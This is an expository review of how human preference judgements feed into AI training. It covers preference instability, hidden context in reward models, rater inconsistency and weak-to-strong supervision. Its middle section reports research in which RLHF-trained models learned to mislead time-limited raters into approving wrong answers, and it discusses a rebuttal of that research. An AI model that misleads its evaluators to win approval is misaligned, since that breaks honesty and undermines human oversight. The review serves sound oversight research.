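Another possible explanation for these results is that an auction shows people what others will accept for a bet, so they may lower their price for the long shot without learning anything about their own tastes. Plott's process also depends on feedback, such as seeing how often a bet pays over repeated plays. Someone who compares two poems about a goldfish never sees a result that could show they chose wrongly.

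If people discover their preferences over time, a system should give more weight to later choices, as with the film viewer who was still trying out genres. If people construct their preferences as they choose, later choices are no closer to a true preference, and collecting more data with one method only gives a more precise estimate of preferences as that method shapes them.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in 2003 that people can make orderly choices without a settled view of what the options are worth. They asked people whether they would buy goods such as wine and computer accessories at a price formed from the last digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. People with higher numbers offered more, yet their offers were still consistent with one another, with higher prices for better wines. The researchers called this coherent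 arbitrariness.

Suppose, for example, that two people agree that three wines are worth 1, 2 and 3 times some basic amount, but an irrelevant number has set that amount at $5 for the first person and $15 for the second. The first will offer $5, $10 and $15 for the wines, and the second will offer $15, $30 and $45. Both rank the wines identically and never contradict themselves. But if every bottle costs $20, the first buys nothing and the second buys two. A system could trust such people's comparisons between wines, but not their comparisons between wine and money. Ratings have the same problem when a fixed score counts as a pass, because a rater's first few cases may determine where on the scale they put everything else.

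### Going round in circles

People can also contradict themselves, or each other, within a single method. Suppose they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 3 to 1. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same score, as it does for the milder cycle of 60% majorities and as it would if people tossed a coin for every pair. No set of scores can match these preferences, because the log-odds are ln 3 = 1.10 for each pair and add up to 3.30 around the cycle, while the differences between scores must add up to zero: (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0.

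Thomas Saaty's consistency index for pairwise judgements separates the two cases. Each entry below gives the odds in favour of the row's option over the column's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |

If the odds came from a single set of scores, they would multiply. With A ahead of B by 3 to 1 and B ahead of C by 3 to 1, A would be ahead of C by 9 to 1. In that case the table's largest eigenvalue equals the number of options. (An eigenvalue is a number λ for which multiplying the table by some list of weights returns the same list, λ times as large.) In the cycle, the weights (1, 1, 1) work, because every row adds up to 1 + 3 + 1/3 = 4.33. With n options, the index is

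(λ − n) / (n − 1) = (4.33 − 3) / 2 = 0.67.

The coin-tossers' table contains only ones, so λ is 3 and the index is 0. Tables of three options filled in at random have an average index of about 0.5 to 0.6, and under Saaty's rule of thumb an index of up to a tenth of that average is acceptable.

The index doesn't show whose judgements are inconsistent. Three equal groups that rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B produce a cycle of 2-to-1 majorities, with an index of 0.25, although every member has a consistent ranking. If everyone answered all three questions and the result is a cycle of 3-to-1 majorities, however, at least a quarter of them must have given circular answers. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so in a group of such people the majorities can add up to at most 200%, but 3-to-1 majorities add up to 225%.

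They need not have been careless. For example, someone might compare three chatbot replies in pairs and always pick the one that is better on two of three criteria.

| Reply | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Suppose a person compares options on accuracy, warmth and brevity, and always prefers the one that is better on at least two of the three. A beats B on accuracy and warmth, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on warmth and brevity. The person therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will give the same answers next month because the rule is fixed.

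### When raters use different criteria

Raters may instead each use a single criterion without saying which. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a "helpful" reply may mean an informative one to one person, an emotionally supportive one to another and a practical one to a third. Asking the same raters again won't reveal the problem, because each applies their own meaning consistently. If they disagree only because they understood the question differently, the right response would be to clarify the question rather than personalise the system.

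Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the training data "hidden context". They show that if every pair is equally common in the data, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average share of wins against the others. This happens because fitting adjusts the scores until each option's predicted share of wins matches its observed share, and an option with a higher score has a higher predicted share.

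Ranking options by the share of comparisons they win can give an order that depends on which other options are in the data. Suppose a chatbot can answer a risky question fully, answer it partly or refuse, and raters compare every pair of replies equally often. If 60% of raters judge by helpfulness and rank the replies in that order, while 40% judge by safety and rank them in reverse, the full answer wins 60% of its comparisons, the partial answer 50% and the refusal 40%. If the data also include a badly written version of the partial answer, which everyone ranks just below the original, the original partial answer wins about 67% of its comparisons and overtakes the full answer, which still wins 60%.

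| Reply | Average share of wins before | Average share of wins after |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 60% | 60% |
| Partial answer | 50% | 67% |
| Badly written partial answer | (not included) | 33% |
| Refusal | 40% | 40% |

The partial answer moves into first place, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three. Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count voting rule, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters have the same incentive.

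The fit recovers the order of the options' average values if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. In general, no method can recover that order from comparisons alone, however many there are.

They tested this on a dataset of chatbot replies in which some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They trained one scoring model on each kind of comparison and a third on both kinds, without labels to tell them apart. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness did so 52% of the time, and the one trained on harmlessness did so 4% of the time. The combined model did so 25% of the time, a compromise that matched neither set of instructions.

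### Whether raters repeat their own choices

Developers who train chatbots on comparisons rarely ask the same person to compare the same replies twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons.

That figure has more than one explanation. If each person picks one of the two replies with probability p each time, they agree with themselves p² + (1 − p)² of the time, which is 68% when p is 0.8. But if people have a firm preference in 36% of cases and choose at random in the rest, they also agree with themselves 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68% of the time. Every comparison contains some information in the first case, whereas nearly two thirds contain none in the second. Both calculations simplify the real data, in which people could also answer "about the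 same".

People repeated their choice less reliably when they had called one reply "slightly better" than when they had called it "much better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. But in the gambling experiments, people who reversed their preference had felt as strongly as those who didn't. Strength of feeling may therefore predict whether someone will repeat an answer to the same question, but not whether they will keep the same preference when asked a different question.

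Raters can be more consistent when they describe replies instead of choosing between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two replies were on a five-point scale and later scored some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases and never differed by more than one point. Different people agreed much less, with a reliability of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One would expect this if each person had their own stable idea of similarity, although 24 cases are few.

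Wording can affect a person's judgement more than the passage of time does. In a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at three pairs of paraphrased prompts. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

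Leaving highly inconsistent people out of this dataset reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings are biased towards leniency. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Either way, the inconsistent ratings don't cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting them would improve a trained model.

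### What a system can do about it

The remedies detect different problems, and none of them detects all of them.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A "no preference" button | People who would otherwise guess | Preferences that depend on the method of asking |
| Repeating the question | Guesses, and changes of mind if the system records dates | Stable but arbitrary answers, and cycles produced by a fixed rule |
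| Asking in a second way | Preferences that one method creates | Which of two conflicting answers to believe |
| Deliberation before choosing | The criteria people are using | Whether the discussion created the view |
| Keeping several candidate views | Conflicts that a single score hides | How much weight each view deserves |

A "don't know" button is easy to add, and Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding that option changed the pattern of answers dramatically. But the system has to store the undecided answers separately. Suppose that 20 people choose A and 80 press the button. Discarding the 80 makes A look like a unanimous favourite. Counting each of them as half a vote for each option gives A 60%, the same figure we would expect if they had guessed. People may also prefer giving a vague answer to admitting that they have no view. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward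 Modeling* had an "about the same" option, but still gave many "slightly better" answers that they didn't repeat.

Repeating questions lets a system compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of how household and other robots should act on their own initiative, asked every participant about the same 20 scenarios twice and weighted each person's answers by how often they stayed the same. This method preserves minority preferences that a comparison with the group would treat as errors. However, it gives full weight to a stable answer that started from an arbitrary number, and less weight to someone who was learning between the two rounds.

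Deliberation resolved most of the reversals in the gambling interviews, and nine of the 11 students changed at least one answer. But the experimenter had told reluctant students that their answers could be called irrational and had grown steadily more insistent, so it is unclear whether the students discovered what they wanted or gave in. When people lack the time or knowledge to judge an answer, discussion may instead help by supplying facts.

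The same person can deliberate about a question and reach different conclusions depending on how it is introduced. Suppose that someone has never thought about population ethics, which asks how to weigh the number of people who will live against how well their lives go. A system simulates a hundred reasonable ways of introducing them to the subject. In 45 they decide that the total amount of wellbeing matters most, in 15 that the average does, and in 40 they settle on a compromise. The simulations already show every opinion the person might form, so gathering more information won't settle which one is theirs, and somebody still has to decide how to act on the range of results.

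Consider two policies, scored from 0 to 1 under each view.

| View | Share of simulations | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 45% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average wellbeing | 15% | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Compromise | 40% | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Rounding to the most common view selects X. Weighting the views by their shares gives X a score of 0.61 and Y a score of 0.72, so it selects Y. Weighting the views equally or judging each policy by its worst score also selects Y. These calculations assume that a score of 1 means the same under every view, which the simulations can't establish.

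Siththaranjan and colleagues built a version of this remedy for comparisons. Their models give each reply a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, each range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability of preferring A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, people prefer A 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 0.2, they almost always do. Wide ranges suggest that something outside the data is influencing the judgements. When the researchers combined the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the share of the variation in scores that the replies themselves explained fell to 53%, from 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone.

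They then ranked replies by a score near the bottom of each range. In a second version of the method, which divides the range into fixed steps, this reduced the preference for harmful replies on jailbreaks from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness on harmless questions. Part of the reduction came from using a low score, because a reply that one group of raters strongly disliked then lost even if the other group loved it. That suits a chatbot facing dangerous requests, but with the two poems about a goldfish, it would favour whichever one nobody strongly disliked.

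## Raters judging answers they cannot check

Some people who rate chatbot answers have no settled view to report. Others judge questions that have right answers but lack the time or knowledge to find them. A rater with three minutes cannot read a long story closely, and few people can check a claim about control theory. These raters still have to choose an answer, and developers train models on their choices.

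### From comparisons to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on raters' comparisons in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to give each answer a single score. For each comparison, they adjust the reward model to reduce the penalty −ln(P), where P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's choice, calculated from the two scores. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, it is 1.31. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has read.

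In the second stage, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Neither stage checks whether an answer is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish among what developers want (such as a correct program), what raters approve of, and what the reward model scores highly. Training directly increases only the reward model's score.

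Raters who often make mistakes can still be useful. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers to hard questions are right, and that raters approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 52% of all answers, and 46% of the approved answers are right, so favouring approved answers looks like an improvement. But training can make the wrong answers more convincing. If raters come to approve 70% of the wrong answers, overall approval can rise to 73% even though still only 30% of the model's answers are right.

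Reinforcement learning makes any high-scoring answer more common, including answers that score well only because raters misjudge them. Behavioural cloning has this problem to a lesser degree. A clone of a novice repeats the novice's mistakes, but its training does not reward it for finding new ones.

### Rater error before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people, using two tasks with an answer key. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Three to five people had determined the correct answer without a time limit. In the programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

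The researchers started with two small models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they trained one version with a general reward model, based on users' comparisons of chatbots, and another with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This was a reasonable imitation of the raters, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Raters' judgements had a correlation of 0.59 with this reward, 0.63 with other raters' judgements and only 0.49 with actual correctness.

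Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers had already dismissed the least accurate and most careless applicants, and they paid more for correct judgements. The raters judged answers to 250 questions per task and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

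| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in the model's accuracy don't affect it. In the reading task, the raters started only slightly better than chance, and in one version they ended up worse than chance.

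Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the reading raters and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. When the researchers instead used the answer key to reward the model for correct answers, correctness improved and raters' approval of wrong answers rose much less.

### What the reward model could not see

The experiment is dated, since its models are far weaker than current ones. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-examination on ICLR Blogposts that started from the original code, also found a serious problem with the training. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before the model received them. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward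 model did not receive the story at all, but the human raters did, so it had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate.

The re-examiners then repeated the training for the general reward model, using the full stories and a newer base model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. But the reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy as it had in the original, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result. They did not rerun the other two cases or repeat the study with human raters. In the programming task, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

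Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the post, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*. They argued that truncation is common in popular training software, and that withholding the story imitates real supervision because people with little time cannot check a long text either. But their raters could at least consult the story, and the paper had presented the set-up as standard practice.

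The raters did make errors, but the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training causes them. It shows what can happen when the reward carries almost no information about correctness. If the model can instead find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it, being correct becomes a good way to earn approval. The re-examiners accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute how strongly this experiment supports it.

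### Raters and newer models

More recent studies have measured how well people judge newer models' answers, but not whether training makes those answers harder to judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to use the web to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, according to labels from more careful raters. An AI system that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

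A majority vote among about five people raised accuracy to 80.6%. If everyone had erred independently and all the sentences had been equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The difference suggests that some sentences misled most of the people who read them, and more raters would not help with those. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes one habit that could cause shared errors. Over three rounds of evaluation, its raters tended to treat dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

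Experts also have trouble checking answers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check long research reports written by AI systems. Each expert proposed questions in a field where they had published, then picked the three reports they felt most confident about. Among the claims to be checked, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, most of which they had made by inserting an error into a genuine sentence. The experts classified only 60.8% of these correctly. Because 120 were false, rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. Only 23 were true, so at least 33 of the experts' 56 mistakes were false claims they accepted.

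### Psychiatrists who disagree

Without an answer key, researchers often check whether raters agree with one another. Raw agreement can be misleading, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that the paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, reported agreement of 72–77% without any such correction. If chance agreement on each comparison was 50%, kappa was between 0.44 and 0.54. (Because the raters ranked several answers and worked in changing groups, the review recommends a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha.)

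In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to invented messages about mental health. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential for harm. They had detailed descriptions of every score and had spent 90 minutes practising together.

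The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the researchers counted anything below 0.40 as poor. Raters disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4. In interviews, Rater C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

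Averaging the ratings makes the statistics look better. If a single rater has an ICC of R, the average of k raters has one of

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

Averaging the ratings raises the figure for all eight qualities together from 0.269 for one psychiatrist to 0.525 for three. But when A gives a 4 and C gives a 2, their average of 3 matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

Averaging across a larger panel can conceal even lower single-rater reliability. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), counselling experts rated simulated sessions in Japanese between an AI counsellor and an AI client. On four scales, ICCs were 0.20–0.26 for single raters and 0.79–0.84 for averaged ratings. By the formula above, that increase would take about 15 raters, but only eight to ten experts rated each session. With nine raters, the formula gives about 0.69–0.76.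 On a fifth scale, the single-rater ICC was 0.03. The simulated clients rarely resisted the counsellor's suggestions, so the experts had few chances to observe what that scale measured.

That last result shows that an ICC can also be low because the answers hardly differ on the quality being rated, so even small differences between raters account for most of the variation. This may have lowered the psychiatrists' ICC too, since their scores for an answer typically lay about half a point from their average.

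### Error or a different standard

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had coherent but incompatible approaches. Psychiatrist A put safety first, B asked whether an answer would encourage someone to seek help, and C stressed cultural context. The scores for boundaries support this well, because C applied one stated rule almost every time.

The evidence for the other qualities is less clear. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so nobody can tell how much of the variation came from individual psychiatrists being inconsistent. The interviews took place after the rating, and the psychiatrists may have described their approach more neatly than they had applied it.

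The paper also describes the scale for potential harm in two incompatible ways. It defines 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treats C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger than the other raters. If 5 was the best score, C rated the answers safer than the other two did, and C's approach looks less like the strict one described in the interviews.

Showing a rater new evidence is a practical way to distinguish a mistake from a difference in standards. A rater who accepted an invented statistic will usually withdraw the judgement after seeing the real one. Raters A and C both already knew that the answers contained no explicit reminder, so pointing this out again would not resolve their disagreement, which was about whether the omission mattered.

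If one psychiatrist is consistently half a point stricter than another, the difference disappears when they compare two answers instead of rating them, but differences in criteria remain. B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, while C's had a correlation of only 0.05. Raters who differ like this could choose opposite answers from the same pair, and a reward model would treat the hidden context, here their different criteria, as noise.

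Experts' agreement also depends on which quality they are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from chatbots. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing.

### Time, experience and rubrics

More time can increase a rater's mastery if the answer is in something they can read. Wen and colleagues relied on this when they took their answer key from people who had no time limit. But they did not test the same raters under different time limits, so we don't know how much a few extra minutes would help. In the programming task, raters spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before (558 seconds versus 540), but still made more mistakes.

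Practice had a clearer effect in Jain and colleagues' study. Individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round with the same pool of raters. Different people from that pool may have taken part, which could explain some of the increase. The researchers measured accuracy against an answer key, so any improvement in the raters themselves is a gain in mastery.

Domain experts know what to look for, but they may still lack the time to trace every claim in a report. Huang and colleagues' well-qualified experts still missed many errors. Experts may also have more developed reasons than lay people for disagreeing about standards.

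Rubrics mainly make ratings more uniform. Narrow questions help raters agree. In *MiraMind* (2025), two evaluators agreed on 83–92% of judgements about the reasoning in AI answers on mental health, and settled the rest by discussion. These figures are not corrected for chance. If each evaluator had passed 90% of cases at random, they would have agreed 82% of the time. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a stronger example, in which pairs of annotators labelled 812 web tasks for problems such as ambiguous instructions and reached a kappa of 0.83, a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

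The psychiatrists' rubric did not have this effect, although a stricter one might. If it required an explicit statement that the user is talking to an AI, A and C would probably give the same scores. But whoever wrote the rubric would have chosen C's standard over A's, and neither psychiatrist would have become a better judge. A rubric raises mastery only when it directs raters to a check they would otherwise have missed, such as opening the cited source.

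### Search results and model-written critiques

Tools can help raters check answers themselves. Jain and colleagues showed people different parts of their AI system's work on 280 sentences for which the system had low confidence. Only showing search results and quotations from web pages, without the system's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3%. When the system's verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

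Showing the reasoning and the verdict as well helped people more when the system was right, but made them less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. This makes ratings more uniform but not necessarily better. It also makes a majority vote less reliable, because raters who see the same wrong verdict tend to make the same mistake.

Dividing the work between the AI system and people gave the best results. The system rated the sentences it was confident about, and people with search results rated the other 280. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the system alone. But in the later round, when raters had more experience, search results no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the system's reasoning, verdict and confidence made their ratings significantly worse.

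A model can also help raters by writing critiques that point out flaws in an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people with critiques found flaws in 78% of the model answers they examined, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Most of the flaws they reported drew on the model's critiques, and the biggest increase was in minor flaws, so the higher count does not show that they judged the answers more accurately. Jain and colleagues summarise later work in which CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises computer code, did better than individual people, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

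Huang and colleagues' hidden claims give a more direct measure. After working alone, their experts reviewed an AI fact-checker's verdicts and supporting evidence, and could change their own answers. They did this three times, each with a stronger system, and their accuracy rose from 60.8% alone to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%. The researchers' breakdown of the first review can be converted into numbers of claims.

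| Before the review | Claims | Expert right after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and system both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert wrong, system right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, system wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Expert and system both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The first system was right on 104 of the 143 claims, or 73%, so the experts ended up more accurate than both the system and their own earlier judgements. They usually kept their answer when it was right and the system was wrong, so they were not simply copying it. This looks like a real gain in mastery of the particular claims, although some of it may come from looking at the claims a second time. The three reviews together took about half as much expert time as the original checking. The gain depended on the system finding evidence that the experts had missed. On the 16 claims that both had got wrong, no expert found the right answer during the first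 review.

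## Weak supervisors training stronger models, and questions with no answer key

Huang and colleagues' experts became more accurate when an AI system showed them evidence, because they could still recognise good evidence. People who supervise a system that knows far more than they do may not be able to, and many of their labels on hard questions will be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. A much larger model learned from the small model's labels and usually became more accurate than the small model. The researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

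### How much of the gap a student recovers

The experiment needs three models. The weak supervisor is a small model trained on correct answers. It labels new examples, with some mistakes, and the strong student trains on those labels. The ceiling is a copy of the strong model trained on correct answers, and it shows what the student could have done with a perfect supervisor. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

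PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0. PGR becomes unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With scores of 60%, 61% and 62%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the student's score changes PGR by 0.5.

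Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The table gives their results.

| Task | PGR with plain training | As the student gets larger | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
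| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT replies a person preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Changes little | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences |

The researchers list the difference between the language and preference results as an open question, but their other experiments suggest that it depends partly on what the student already knows. The largest models could do many of the language tasks almost as well after seeing five examples in a prompt as after full training. Similar questions had probably appeared in the text the models first learned from. The student therefore had little to learn from the weak labels except which task to do.

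In chess, the models had seen many games by good players, but those games recorded the moves people made, which were not always the best ones. Some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did before it received any labels. PGR can be positive even when this happens. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, its student solves 30% and the ceiling is 50%. PGR is then 0.33, but if the strong model could already solve 35% before it received the weak labels, they made it worse.

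For the preference task, the extra training on conversations raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. This supports the view that the student had not clearly represented what it was supposed to predict. The answer key also differs here, because the "correct" reply is whichever one a rater chose. A student that judged replies better than the raters would be marked wrong when it disagreed with them.

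### Which errors a student copies

A student can surpass its supervisor if it already represents the right concept and cannot easily represent the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor labels science answers as true or false and gets a random 30% wrong. Nothing in the questions predicts which labels are wrong, so the pattern that fits the labels best is still the difference between true and false answers. This is the clean-up effect from the pole-balancing experiments, with a larger model in place of a pruned tree. If the supervisor gets the longest questions wrong, the student can learn to get them wrong too.

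Burns and colleagues tested both cases on a set of science questions. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers a language model uses to represent each question. When the supervisor used some of these numbers and the student used all of them, the student could imitate the supervisor perfectly and was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead made equally accurate labels by flipping correct answers at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels. They then added random flips to the labels of a supervisor the student could imitate. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

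A high PGR is therefore possible even if the student inherits every systematic error. Suppose a supervisor is systematically wrong on 10% of questions, and random flips then change 20% of its labels. The labels are right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A student that corrects only the random flips is right 90% of the time. If the ceiling is 100%, PGR is (90 − 74)/(100 − 74), or 0.62.

In a more extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to each language question and asked what the student thought. The student could now imitate the supervisor just by copying a word, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

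Students also copy their supervisors more as training continues. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

The researchers' main remedy, the confidence loss, trains the student towards a mixture of the weak label and its own current verdict:

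target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's verdict.

Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% probability that an answer is true, while the student leans towards true, which counts as 1. With α = 0.75, the highest value used, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student becomes more confident in its disagreement. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees, and on some datasets it made results worse. The method also sets the cut-off so that half of the student's predictions in each batch count as true. That was reasonable because the researchers had balanced the datasets, but someone without an answer key may not know the right proportion.

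### Theory since 2023

*Trust Functions* (2026) summarises several explanations of when students improve on their supervisors. One of them, by Charikar and colleagues (2024), relates the improvement to misfit, the extent to which the student fails to reproduce the weak labels. A simple case shows the connection. Suppose that the student picks, from all the rules it can represent, the one closest to the supervisor's answers. If those rules include the correct one, and any blend of two rules is also among them, then

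student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where all three are average squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the student's answers differ from the supervisor's by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. But a student that can reproduce the supervisor exactly has a misfit of zero, and the formula then promises no improvement. This agrees with what Burns and colleagues found in their classifiers.

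*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that most theories give the student some advantage, such as greater capacity, a stronger penalty on complicated rules, or training that stops before the student absorbs the teacher's errors. The paper examines whether a student with none of these advantages can still outperform its teacher. It studies a linear regression in which the student trains to completion on a limited number of newly labelled examples. If there are fewer examples than weights to fit, the student cannot learn everything about the teacher from them, so it may miss some of the teacher's errors along with some of its knowledge.

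*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives another theory, about reward models, which assumes that the strong model already has some knowledge of each task from its initial training. This is close to the original explanation, but it does not address what happens when the model lacks that knowledge.

The similarity between the two models should also matter. At one extreme, a student that agrees with its supervisor on every question has the same accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the experiment with 10,000 training examples per task and compared the students' gains with how similar the models were.

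*Trust Functions* identifies three main remaining limits: students still fall short of models trained on correct answers, they inherit systematic mistakes, and confidently wrong labels do much more damage when the test questions differ from the training questions. It proposes learning which weak labels to trust. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also studies a shift between training and testing, asking whether reward models' gains on one set of preferences hold when the preferences change.

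### From 0.23 to 0.97 on small models

The highest reported PGR comes from AI agents that searched for better training methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (covered in Import AI, April 2026), describes an experiment in which a small open model with about 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with about 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000.

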